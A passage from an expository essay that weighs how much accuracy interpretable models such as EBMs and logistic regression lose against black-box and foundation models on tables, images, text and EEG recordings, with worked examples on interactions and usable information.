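| Price of a diamond | 53,940 | 1,144 | 612 | 514 | +19% |
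| Noise from a wing section | 1,503 | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.11 | +74% |
| Airline passenger's satisfaction | 129,880 | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | about +180% |

Interpretable models lose negligible accuracy in the first five rows, which cover the sort of decision they are supposed to serve, but they lose a lot in the last three. How large a gap looks also depends on how it is reported. In the airline row, the EBM puts about 14 in every 1,000 positive-negative pairs in the wrong order and RealMLP about 5, a nearly threefold difference that looks small when reported as AUROCs of 0.986 and 0.995.

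The accuracy loss in the table also depends heavily on which interpretable model one uses. On bank customers, logistic regression trails RealMLP by 0.098, and the EBM recovers 0.091 of that while staying readable. On diamonds, it recovers 84% of the gap. Judging interpretable models by logistic regression on unprocessed columns would overestimate their accuracy loss several times over. On the Amazon data, however, the EBM does worse than plain logistic regression, and CatBoost, at 0.883, beats both of them and RealMLP. The Amazon columns are all categories, mostly codes for things like managers and roles, and a curve over code numbers has no natural shape.

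There are two reasons to think that TabArena overstates the accuracy loss for the tables Rudin had in mind. First, some of its tables don't consist of meaningful features. One has 1,024 columns that describe the structure of molecules, and another has 30 columns of microwave readings from jars of hazelnut spread. The EBM did badly on both. Second, Erickson and colleagues didn't change the columns, and they warn that feature engineering could change the ranking. Rudin's claim was about data that an analyst has already worked on.

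### Is an average of EBMs still one readable model?

The EBM's rating of 1292 is for a weighted average of several EBMs with different settings. Whether that average is interpretable depends on what is averaged.

Suppose EBM number m computes a score Fₘ(x) = bₘ + Σⱼ gₘⱼ(xⱼ), where gₘⱼ is its curve for variable j. A weighted average of the scores is

Σₘ wₘFₘ(x) = Σₘ wₘbₘ + Σⱼ [Σₘ wₘgₘⱼ(xⱼ)].

The bracket depends only on xⱼ, so it is a single curve for variable j. The average is therefore another GAM and can be read as one. Pairwise terms combine in the same way, but different EBMs may include different pairs, so the combined model can have many more plots than any of its members.

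This is exactly what happens for numerical predictions. For classification, TabArena averages the models' predicted probabilities, so the argument fails. If one EBM gives a patient a score of 4 and another gives 0, the average score is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. But the individual scores correspond to probabilities of 98% and 50%, which average 74%. In general, no set of curves with one per variable can reproduce an average of probabilities. A reader could still plot every member's curves, but would have to calculate the combined prediction.

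The EBM loses little accuracy without averaging across configurations. Its best single configuration had a rating of 1236 and an improvability of 15.0%, compared with 14.4% for the average. Even the single configuration averages eight fits, one for each part of the training data that the benchmark held out in turn. If a hospital insisted on one set of curves, improvability would worsen by less than one percentage point. Neural networks gain more from averaging. RealMLP's rating rose from 1349 to 1569, so the EBM's expected win rate against it is 34% when single configurations are compared, twice the earlier figure.

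### Foundation models have widened the gap

Tabular foundation models improved quickly after the first TabArena results. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), published in May, introduced a model that accepts a million training rows. In a single pass and without tuning, it beat every other type of model on TabArena, including those tuned and averaged for hours. Prior Labs released a successor, TabPFN-3.5, in September.

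By the end of October 2026 the leaderboard had 99 entries. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, printed it in full:

| Method | Elo rating | Improvability | EBM's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1957 | 4.4% | 2% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1859 | 7.6% | 3% |
| TabPFN-3 | 1626 | 11.7% | 11% |
| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | 1476 | 15.1% | 22% |
| EBM, tuned and averaged | 1254 | 20.6% | – |

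The EBM's improvability rose from 14.4% to 20.6% mainly because the best results got better. Any measurement of the accuracy lost to interpretability can shift this way. The lowest achievable error, R*, is fixed for a given task but unknown, so researchers have to compare against the best black box available at the time. A 2019 finding of "no loss" therefore shows only that the interpretable model did as well as the best black boxes of 2019.

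By the same rough conversion as before, the EBM's error is now about 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's and 11% higher than TabPFN-3's. If Kumo-Tabular had an AUROC of 0.85 on some table, we would expect the EBM to have about 0.82. This loss is real, but far smaller than one would guess from a win rate of 2%.

Even this may be too pessimistic, because a few tables on which the best models are nearly perfect can strongly affect average improvability. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compared its model with Google's TabFM and traced most of the difference in average improvability to two tables, the hazelnut spread and a set of Polish bankruptcies. The leading models now have AUROCs above 0.997 on both, so tiny absolute differences become large percentage differences in error. The EBM scored 0.976 on the hazelnut table in 2025, so its error there is at least eight times the lowest and its improvability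 is more than 87%. That table alone accounts for about 1.7 of the EBM's 20.6 points.

A model's rating also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. The EBM's expected win rate against RealMLP was 17% on the first leaderboard and is 22% on this one.

It is less clear how well foundation models perform outside tidy benchmarks. Prior Labs reports that tuned neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on very large tables and in tests where the model must predict for a later period or for a new group, such as a hospital missing from the training data. Those situations are common in practice. BeyondArena, a harder benchmark that includes them, has published results for linear models but not for EBMs, so its results don't show how much accuracy a GAM would lose there.

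### Ties and wins in medicine

Foundation models have been less impressive on clinical data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN v2.5 with twelve older methods on twelve yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer had spread. The datasets had between 788 and 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best older method on two tasks and did worse on ten, though most differences were within 0.02 AUROC. It also took a median of 5.5 times as long to run.

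The study shows that one kind of black box did no better than another. It doesn't support interpretable models, because the winners among the older methods were all black boxes. LightGBM came first on six tasks, another boosting method on four, and CatBoost and a random forest on one each. Logistic regression and a single decision tree were among the twelve methods but never came first.

Other clinical comparisons disagree. Shaktah and colleagues counted 21 earlier ones, twelve of them by a single research group. TabPFN did better in seven, older methods did better in seven, and the other seven had mixed results. Many of these studies used private data, and they differed in how they filled in missing values and tuned the models, so some of the disagreement may be unrelated to the models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues add that clinical evaluations of foundation models have mostly used modest numbers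 of patients.

However, TabPFN's wins on small datasets matter for the theory. A pretrained network is less likely than other flexible models to fit noise in a small sample, because it has learned from a vast number of other tables what real patterns tend to look like. Erickson and colleagues found foundation models strongest on tables with at most 10,000 training rows, where one would once have expected logistic regression to be safest.

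None of the twelve older methods in Shaktah and colleagues' study was a GAM. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested GAMs in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables, in 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. A strict trade-off would mean that a more readable model is always less accurate, so their conclusion is compatible with a modest average loss like the one on TabArena. Their study predates the strongest foundation models.

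*A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables. EBMs did especially well at predicting numbers. The study has no black-box baseline, so it can't show how much accuracy interpretable models lose, but it can help identify the best interpretable model for a given kind of table before anyone compares it with a black box.

### Which tables fit the claim

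If a loss of about 0.005 AUROC is tolerable, Rudin's claim holds for GAMs on the heart-attack survey, both credit tables and the diabetes table. For plain logistic regression, it holds on the heart-attack survey and the diabetes table but fails on both credit tables. It fails on wing noise and diamond prices for every interpretable model that TabArena tested.

The most likely explanation for the failures is interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. An EBM can represent interactions between two variables but not among three. For an extreme example, suppose that three independent inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the outcome is their product. Knowing any two inputs still leaves a 50% chance of guessing the outcome. Every curve and pairwise term in a GAM such as an EBM is then flat, and the model does no better than chance.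 A neural network can learn the product, but so can a decision tree with three levels of questions, which is easy to read. The EBM's deficit relative to a given black box is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model, since another interpretable model might do better.

Real interactions are rarely so extreme, and sometimes a change of scale removes them. If a diamond's price is roughly a factor for weight times a factor for colour times a factor for clarity, no sum of curves gives the price. But the logarithm of a product is a sum:

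log(price) = log(weight factor) + log(colour factor) + log(clarity factor).

A GAM that predicts the logarithm could fit this exactly. TabArena did not apply such transformations by hand, and an analyst who did might close part of the 19% gap. The noise of a wing section depends jointly on frequency, air speed, angle and size, and it is harder to think of a transformation that would separate their effects.

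Sample size affects the accuracy gap less than one might expect. The heart-attack survey has hundreds of thousands of rows and shows almost no gap, while the wing table has 1,503 and shows a large one. More rows help a black box only if the data contain a pattern that the simple model cannot represent. However, a small sample makes the gap hard to detect. On the diabetes table, each model's AUROC varied by about 0.023 from one split of the data to the next, so the EBM's lead of 0.004 over RealMLP could easily be luck. A hospital with 768 patients cannot tell whether a readable model loses it 0.01 in AUROC, but a bank with 150,000 customers can measure a loss of that size with confidence.

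Foundation models make it quick to check how much accuracy an interpretable model loses on a new table. TabPFN-3.5 needs no tuning and takes about two seconds per thousand training rows on a good graphics card. If it does no better than an EBM on the same columns, there is little reason to give up the EBM. If it does much better, the analyst knows that the EBM's curves have missed a pattern in the columns, and can look for a missing interaction or a better scale before deciding whether to use the black box.

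## How much do they lose on pixels, sound and text?

An interpretable model that reads the raw input directly loses no accuracy to feature extraction, because nothing has been discarded beforehand. Any accuracy it loses relative to a deep network is therefore due to the model itself. That loss was small on most tables of meaningful features, but it is large on pixels, even when the images are small and uncluttered.

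### Handwritten digits

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, and the digit always has a standard size and sits in the centre. A linear classifier gives each digit d a score,

s_d = b_d + Σⱼ w_dj xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the brightness of pixel j, and picks the digit with the highest score. It has 7,850 weights and constants in all, which anyone can display as ten images. In tests from 1998, it got 12% of the test digits wrong. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, got 0.95% wrong. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image, so it can pick up a stroke wherever the stroke falls.

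| Model | Error on the original images | Error on straightened digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12% | 8.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Network with one layer of 300 hidden units | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% | – |

The number of free parameters doesn't explain the gap. LeNet-1, a smaller convolutional network, had about 2,600 free parameters, a third as many as the linear classifier, but made a seventh as many errors (1.7%).

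The right-hand column shows the results after the researchers used the human knowledge that people write at a slant, and sheared each digit until it stood upright. This removed almost a third of the linear classifier's errors and half of those made by nearest neighbours, a method that gives a new image the label of the most similar training images.

The size of the accuracy loss depends on whether nearest neighbours counts as interpretable. A person can look at the stored digits that decided the answer and judge whether they resemble the new one, although the similarity itself is a sum over hundreds of pixels. If that is good enough, interpretable models lose about two percentage points on straightened digits. If only the linear classifier counts, they lose about eight, or nearly twelve on the original images.

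The best networks soon made almost no errors on MNIST. Deng (2012), in *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research*, gives the record error rate at that time as 0.27%, or 27 mistakes in 10,000, by a committee of convolutional networks. An ensemble reached 0.18% in 2018. Some of the test digits are barely legible, so there is little room for further improvement.

### The ImageNet result of 2012

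In an ordinary photograph, the object can appear anywhere and at any size, so a linear classifier with one weight per pixel is nearly useless. People who wanted to use linear classifiers on photographs therefore designed features first. The ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, compared their systems with deep networks. Competitors trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and had to sort others into 1,000 categories. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a system's five guesses was right.

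AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. It worked on raw pixel values and had 60 million parameters. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. A team from the University of Tokyo came second with 26.2%, using designed features and linear classifiers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own history, describes 2012 as a turning point.

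This ten-point gap does not measure the cost of interpretability, because nobody could interpret the losing systems either. The runners-up began with descriptors such as SIFT, which summarises the directions of edges in a small patch of the photograph. They combined these into a Fisher vector, a long list of numbers that records how the patches in one photograph differ from typical patches. The University of Oxford's entry, which used the same approach, described each photograph with vectors of about 135,000 numbers. Xerox and the French institute INRIA submitted one version of their system with about a million numbers per photograph, which had an error of 27.1%, and another with 64,000, which had an error of 33.4%.

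People had designed every step of these features, but no entry in the resulting list had a name, so the features aren't meaningful by the definition used so far. The 2012 result measures the advantage of learned features over designed ones when both are unreadable. A classifier restricted to a few dozen nameable properties would presumably have done worse than 26%, so an interpretable model would probably have lost more than ten points of accuracy even then.

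This loss has grown since. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning top-5 error as 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, the classification contest's last year. A trained person's error rate on the same task is about 5%. Researchers now usually report the stricter top-1 accuracy, which allows only one guess. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for a linear classifier trained on the features of an already trained network, so linear classifiers evidently work very well on photographs once a network has supplied the features.

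### Adding up patches

The networks' advantage could come partly from better features and partly from combining them in ways that people can't follow. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, separated the two by building BagNet, a network that can combine its evidence only by adding.

A BagNet divides a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into small overlapping patches. A deep network h turns each patch x_p into 2,048 numbers, without access to the rest of the photograph. A linear classifier turns those numbers into evidence for each category, and the BagNet averages the evidence over all N patches:

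score for category c = (1/N) Σ_p w_c · h(x_p).

The formula doesn't include the positions of patches or any relation between them. Painting over one patch changes the score by the same amount whatever the rest of the photograph contains. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bicycle" than an actual bicycle would.

Despite this limitation, a BagNet with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the photograph each, included the right category in its top five predictions 87.6% of the time. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, its accuracy was 80.5%, roughly the same as AlexNet's. The best older system that counted hand-designed local features had reached about 75%.

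These figures show roughly where the error comes from. Replacing designed patch features with learned ones, while still only adding up evidence, cut the error from about 25% to 12.4%. VGG-16, an ordinary deep network that Brendel and Bethge used for comparison, can freely combine distant parts of the photograph. Its error was 9.9%, so this ability gained it at most a few points. The 2017 winner's error was about ten points lower than the BagNet's 12.4%. Part of that gap must come from larger shapes and interactions between parts, and Brendel and Bethge found stronger interactions in deeper, more accurate networks. But the 2017 winner also differed from a BagNet in other ways, so ten points is a generous estimate of the accuracy lost by only adding up evidence.

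VGG-16 seems to rely heavily on local evidence. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs, keeping local textures but destroying overall shapes, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. People find the scrambled versions much harder to recognize.

A BagNet resembles a GAM, but it has one score per patch instead of one curve per variable. A person can plot a GAM's curve because its input is a single number, whereas a deep network computes the score for a 33 × 33 colour patch from 3,267 numbers. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for the way the model combines evidence from patches, so the 12.4% error belongs to a model in which only the last step is readable.

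That last step is still informative. Brendel and Bethge listed the patches that gave the most evidence for each category and found that their model recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers against a greenish background. Anglers often pose with their catch, so fingers do predict the label in this collection, and the problem doesn't show up in the accuracy figures. The model also mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the photograph included green cucumber.

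### Words are better raw material than pixels

Text is also raw input, but simple models lose far less accuracy on it. In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from their text. They used 10,000 reviews in each of four product categories, with equal numbers for each rating from one to five stars, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

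The researchers turned each review into numbers in three ways. The simplest counts how often each word appears. TF-IDF also counts words but gives less weight to those that appear in many reviews. Word2Vec replaces each word with a list of numbers that a small neural network has learned from the words that appear near it. Several classifiers then took these numbers as input.

Atrey and colleagues also tested BERT, a transformer network from 2018 that processes each word in the context of the others. Their version had already learned to rate product reviews. They used it alone, and also gave its rating to the other classifiers as an extra input. Averaged over the four product categories, the accuracies were:

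| Classifier | Word counts | TF-IDF | Word2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 48.0% | 50.5% | 44.7% |
| Neural network | 50.0% | 50.8% | 42.1% |
| Logistic regression with BERT's rating added | 52.0% | 55.4% | 53.8% |
| Neural network with BERT's rating added | 50.4% | 50.4% | 42.7% |

BERT alone scored 54.6%, about four points more than logistic regression on TF-IDF, which has one weight per word for each star rating. The logistic regression made 9% more errors than BERT, whereas the linear classifier on handwritten digits made almost thirteen times as many errors as LeNet-5.

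The table also separates the accuracy lost by using a simpler model from the accuracy lost by using TF-IDF columns. On the same columns, changing from logistic regression to a neural network gained only 0.3 points, so the simpler model lost almost no accuracy. BERT's advantage must come mostly from information that the columns leave out, chiefly word order. "The case is good, not bad" and "The case is bad, not good" contain the same words, so any model that only counts words must give both the same rating. But most unhappy customers use words like "broken", "returned" and "refund", so word counts are enough to rate their reviews.

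Words are already close to meaningful features because people have developed them over centuries of use. A BagNet has to learn the equivalent for image patches, and counting the pixels of each colour in a photograph would reveal very little about which of 1,000 objects it shows.

The four-point gap may understate the loss in accuracy. Atrey and colleagues removed punctuation and common words before the tests, which does little harm to a model that counts words but could deprive BERT of context. BERT is also small and old compared with current language models. Logistic regression was trained on these particular reviews, whereas BERT had been trained beforehand. No model can predict ratings well if customers who write similar reviews give different numbers of stars. Most of the errors that Atrey and colleagues examined confused neighbouring ratings, such as two stars and three.

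### A score for interpretability

Atrey and colleagues wanted to plot accuracy against interpretability with real numbers on both axes, which DARPA's chart lacked. They asked 20 experts to rate each type of model from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for simplicity, transparency and explainability. If S, T and E are a model's average ratings and P is its number of parameters, its score is

0.2 × (S/S_max + T/T_max + E/E_max) + 0.4 × P/P_max,

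where each maximum is the highest value for any model. Higher scores mean less interpretable models. Logistic regression scores 0.22, the neural network 0.57 and BERT 1.00. For a system with several parts, the scores add up. TF-IDF has a score of 0.50, so logistic regression on TF-IDF with BERT's rating as an extra input scores 0.50 + 1.00 + 0.22 = 1.72.

Across 26 such combinations, accuracy tended to rise as interpretability fell, but the trend was weak. Word2Vec is less readable than word counts and was also less accurate with logistic regression. Adding BERT's rating to naive Bayes, another simple classifier, made it worse in three of the four categories when the other inputs were TF-IDF. The most accurate combination in the table above uses logistic regression, and replacing it with a neural network lowered accuracy by five points. But that combination is weak evidence in favor of readable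 models, because one of its inputs is the output of a black-box model.

The accuracy axis is sound, but the interpretability axis is shaky. BERT has 183.7 million parameters and the neural network 67,845, so the last term of the formula gives BERT 0.4 and every other model practically nothing. Atrey and colleagues scored the three ways of representing words based on common perceptions in the field, giving counts 0.25, TF-IDF 0.50 and Word2Vec 0.75. Yet TF-IDF mostly multiplies each count by a fixed number, and a linear model that uses it still has one readable weight per word. It's hard to see why that should reduce interpretability more than logistic regression itself does. The slope of the overall trend therefore doesn't mean much, but the exceptions still hold because they depend mainly on which of two models is easier to read.

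### Sleep stages

Rudin and Carlson advise analysts to consider a neural network for raw time series, as for pixels. But on some medical recordings, simple models with designed features have matched the best networks or come close.

Sleep clinics record a patient's brain waves (EEG), eye movements and muscle activity overnight. An expert then labels each 30-second stretch as wakefulness, one of three depths of non-REM sleep, or REM sleep. In *Do Not Sleep on Traditional Machine Learning*, Van Der Donckt, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022) automated this labeling with 131 features per window of time. Some features describe the shape of the signal, such as how often it crosses zero. Others measure its power in the frequency bands that sleep researchers have long used, such as slow delta waves and faster alpha waves. The researchers computed the features over windows of several lengths and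 included the two stretches before and after the current one. Logistic regression and boosted trees then predicted the stage from 1,048 numbers instead of about 75,000 readings.

The models were scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each stage equal weight, however rare it is. On recordings from 20 people, logistic regression scored 0.809, the same as the best network trained on the same data. On another set, from 22 people, it beat every network trained only on those recordings. A network first trained on other recordings scored higher than logistic regression on both sets.

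The networks were more accurate than logistic regression on datasets with more people. On a set of 78 people, logistic regression classified 82.1% of the stretches correctly, compared with 84.0% for the best network trained only on that set and 84.9% for one first trained on other recordings. The largest gap was on recordings from 62 people in Montreal, where logistic regression scored 0.807, boosted trees 0.817 and the best network 0.847. Since the boosted trees used the same features as logistic regression, about 0.01 of the 0.04 gap comes from using the simpler model and roughly 0.03 from using those features. The network didn't use the muscle recordings, so its advantage might have been larger if it had.

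These models are better described as simple than as interpretable. With 1,048 features and five stages, logistic regression has more than 5,000 weights, and some apply to features like the entropy of the power spectrum sorted into 60 bins. Van Der Donckt and colleagues concede that such models are not fully transparent. The features did not take much expert labour, since all of them came from existing software libraries. This weakens both the usual complaint that designing features is slow and the idea that a doctor could understand the resulting model.

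### Abnormal brain recordings

*Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology* (Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar comparison on the task of telling whether a patient's EEG is normal or shows signs of disease. The researchers used 2,993 recordings from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, keeping 276 for the final test. In earlier papers on this collection, deep networks reached about 85% accuracy or more, against 78.8% for designed features, but the lower figure came from one attempt with a single type of feature, borrowed from speech recognition.

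Gemein and colleagues tested the older approach more fairly. They computed 8,631 features per recording, and separately tried using only 231 numbers that describe how strongly the signals at 21 electrodes vary and move together. This shorter description was the most accurate of the designed features, at 85.87%, while their best network reached 86.16%. On 276 recordings, the difference is less than one recording, and none of the statistical comparisons between models found a significant difference. However, a test this small could easily miss a real advantage of two or three percentage points.

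The two approaches also relied on much the same features of the recordings. Strong slow waves at the temples indicated disease, and alpha waves at the back of the head indicated a normal recording. Gemein and colleagues showed this for one network by disturbing its input in different frequency bands and observing how its predictions changed.

However, none of the classifiers that used the designed features was interpretable. They were random forests, large automatic ensembles and support vector machines, which draw curved boundaries in many dimensions. The study is good evidence that designed features lost little information on this task, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a short scoring system would lose.

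More training data might also let networks break the tie. Gemein and colleagues excluded two other networks that reported 87.3% and 89.1% on the same collection, because those networks had apparently learned from thousands of additional recordings. Disagreement among the neurologists who label the recordings may also explain why so many methods finished at about 86%. As with tables, a tie with the best networks of 2020 or 2022 does not guarantee a tie with later ones.

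### What the recordings have that photographs lack

An EEG channel records from the same place on every patient's head, such as the left temple, so it keeps its meaning across patients, much as a blood pressure column in a table does. But the same pixel may show a fish in one photograph and sky in another.

Gemein and colleagues also summarised up to 20 minutes of EEG by taking the median of each feature across six-second pieces, and keeping the pieces separate did not improve accuracy. A lasting abnormality shows up throughout a recording, so the exact timing of each wave matters little. Sleep stages change during the night, but the mixture of frequencies within 30 seconds contains much of the information an expert needs to identify the stage.

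Clinicians score sleep by written rules that refer to particular kinds of waves, so the designed features measure some of what the clinicians looked for when they labeled the data. Nobody has written comparable pixel-based rules for telling a tench from other fish.

Speech lacks these advantages, although it is also sound and a time series. Engineers have long described speech by its frequencies, but averaging them over a sentence would lose the words, which depend on the order of the sounds. The same word also sounds different depending on the speaker's voice, accent and speed. Speech recognition was one of the first fields in which deep networks displaced designed features. The older recognisers were large statistical systems that nobody could have followed by hand, so their lower accuracy, like that of the runners-up in 2012, is evidence against designed features more than against readable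 models.

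## Why does learning a representation help so much on raw inputs?

A linear classifier is very inaccurate on the pixels of a photograph, but very accurate on the numbers a trained network computes from those pixels. The network changes the form of the information in the photograph, and a two-pixel image is enough to show why form matters.

### Two pixels that match

Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, are each black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, independently of each other. The label is "match" if both have the same colour. Knowing the colour of only one pixel doesn't help predict the label, because the other is still equally likely to be black or white.

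A GAM without pairwise terms gives each image a score F(x₁, x₂) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) and predicts a match with probability σ(F). Because the score is a sum, its four possible values always satisfy

F(0,0) + F(1,1) = F(0,1) + F(1,0).

The matching images are on the left and the others are on the right. A good model would need to give high scores to the matching images and low scores to the others, but the two sides have to be equal.

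The usual training objective, log loss, is −log of the probability that the model gave to the true label. It penalises a confident mistake more than it rewards a confident success, so making the two scores on one side unequal only raises the average loss. The best additive model therefore gives all four images the same score c, and its average loss is

½ log(1 + e⁻ᶜ) + ½ log(1 + eᶜ).

This is lowest at c = 0, where every prediction is ½. The best additive model under log loss is a coin toss.

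An additive model can do better on accuracy than on AUROC here. For example, scores of 1 for two black pixels, −1 for each mixed pair and −3 for two white pixels satisfy the equality. A model with these scores that predicts a match whenever the score is positive gets three of the four images right. But its AUROC is 0.5, because one matching image ranks above both mixed pairs and the other ranks below both. Because of the equality, every additive model here has an AUROC of 0.5.

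One computed feature solves the task: t = 1 if the pixels are the same and 0 if they differ. A network can build it from two weighted sums, with negative values set to zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both pixels are white;

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 only if both are black.

Then t = h₁ + h₂, and logistic regression on t is as accurate as any model can be.

Other readable models can still solve the task with two pixels. A decision tree needs four leaves, and an EBM needs one pairwise term. With three pixels, where the label is whether the number of white ones is even (their parity), pairwise terms fail too, as they did on the product of three inputs, and a tree needs eight leaves. For n pixels a tree needs 2ⁿ leaves, which is 1,024 for ten pixels and impractical for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

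A chain of "same or different" comparisons is much shorter than a tree. It compares the first two pixels, then compares the result with the third pixel, and so on, so ten pixels take nine steps. Each step applies the same small calculation to the previous step's output, which is how a deep network can compactly represent a function that a tree has to represent case by case.

Parity is an extreme case, and in one respect it is harder than classifying photographs. None of the intermediate results in the chain predicts the label better than chance, so a network in training gets no signal that it is making progress. In photographs, partial results do help predict the label, as BagNet's success with small patches showed.

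### Information that a model can use

The feature t adds no information about the label beyond what is in the pixels, even though it seems to. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. By the data processing inequality, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t. In the example both sides equal 1 bit, because the two pixels determine the label and so does t.

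Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolve the puzzle by counting only the information that a given class of models can extract. Let V be the class of allowed models, and let f[x](y) be the probability that model f gives to the true outcome y after receiving x. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average log loss that models in V can approach:

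H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no input (∅):

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The class must include models that ignore their input, which ensures that usable information is never negative.

Let V be the set of additive logistic models. Without any input, the best prediction for the two-pixel task is ½, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. With both pixels as input, the best prediction is still ½, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. With t as input, the model can predict σ(w(t − ½)), and its loss is log₂(1 + e^(−w/2)). That is about 0.01 bits for w = 10 and approaches zero as w grows. No finite weight brings the loss to exactly zero, but usable information is defined by the limit, so it is now 1 bit.

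| Input | Total information about the label | Usable by an additive model | Usable by a tree with four leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Both pixels | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| "Same or different" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so both versions contain the same information about, say, the message's topic. In practice, a language-processing model learns almost nothing from the encrypted version and a great deal from the plain text. Decryption therefore creates usable information without creating any information in the older sense.

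The definition also fits the earlier split of the interpretability cost. If V is the class of readable models and error means log loss, the model cost on an input is the total information in that input minus the part that readable models can use. For two pixels and an additive model, the model cost is the full 1 bit, and computing t first reduces it to zero.

The amount of usable information in an image depends on the choice of V, as the table shows. If V includes every possible model, usable information equals mutual information. Neither usable information nor the accuracy costs measure how hard the feature was to compute or whether people can understand it.

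### What a network builds from pixels

Comparing neighbouring pixels is useful in real images too. A black cup on a white table and a white cup on a black table have opposite pixel values but the same outline. The outline lies where neighbouring pixels differ, so finding it means solving something like the two-pixel task all over the image.

Real pixels have many levels of brightness, so a network's first layer typically computes differences instead of yes-or-no answers. This already gives some tolerance to lighting. If a brighter lamp adds the same amount c to every pixel, then

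(x₁ + c) − (x₂ + c) = x₁ − x₂,

and the difference doesn't change. If the lamp doubles every brightness instead, it doubles every difference, and dividing by the average contrast of the image corrects for that.

A model can tolerate shifts in an image by applying the same filter at every position and keeping the largest response in each neighbourhood. For example, a strip of six pixels might have brightness 1, 1, 8, 8, 1, 1. A filter that subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it gives the responses 0, −7, 0, 7, 0, the largest of which is 7. If the bright bar moves one pixel to the right, the responses become 0, 0, −7, 0, 7, and the largest is still 7. A linear classifier with a weight on the third pixel would receive 8 before the shift and 1 after it.

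Taking the largest response discards the bar's exact position, so the new feature contains less information than the pixels. It is more useful only if that position doesn't matter for the task. Networks usually take the maximum over small areas and repeat the step over several layers. This discards position gradually and preserves rough arrangement, such as whether the eyes are above the mouth.

Later layers combine these results into larger parts. Edges form curves, curves form a wheel, and two wheels with a frame between them suggest a bicycle. Reusing these parts also reduces the number of training examples needed. Once a network can detect wheels, it can use the same detector for cars and prams, whereas a decision tree on pixels would have to learn to detect wheels again for every position and in every branch.

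The features a network learns can also be useful for tasks it was not trained on. In *RoFE*, Qiao, Ma and colleagues (2026) used DINOv3, a network pretrained on images, without changing its weights. They fitted logistic regression to the 768 numbers it computes for each picture. Averaged over 24 classification tasks, most of them difficult, AUROC was 0.70 with ten labelled pictures per class, 0.78 with 100, and 0.82 with all the available labels. A tabular foundation model, which is much more powerful than logistic regression, reached 0.84 with the same inputs and all the labels.

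McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, gave pixels directly to models designed for tables, without a learned representation. Each pixel had its own column, which made 784 columns for handwritten digits and 3,072 for small colour photographs. The first version of TabPFN was competitive when there were very few training images, but it fell behind as the number rose towards 1,000 and came last or second to last overall. Logistic regression also performed poorly.

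The number of columns wasn't the main obstacle. Another of McCarter's tasks was to tell cancer from normal tissue, using only 57 samples with 22,283 columns each. Logistic regression did best, with TabPFN close behind. Each column measures the activity of a particular gene, so it means the same thing for every patient. The exact ranking of the models deserves little weight, because McCarter used default settings throughout and the cancer dataset is tiny. Still, the contrast between the two tasks is what one would expect if having meaningful columns matters more than having few columns.

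### Mixing up the columns of a table

Photographs and tables differ in many ways besides the meaning of their inputs, so a more direct test is to take ordinary tables and destroy the meaning of the columns without losing information. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) did this by rotating the data.

Rotation here has nothing to do with turning a picture on its side. It replaces the columns with mixtures of them. Suppose a table has two columns, age (a) and blood pressure (b), both rescaled to have the same spread. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

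u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2.

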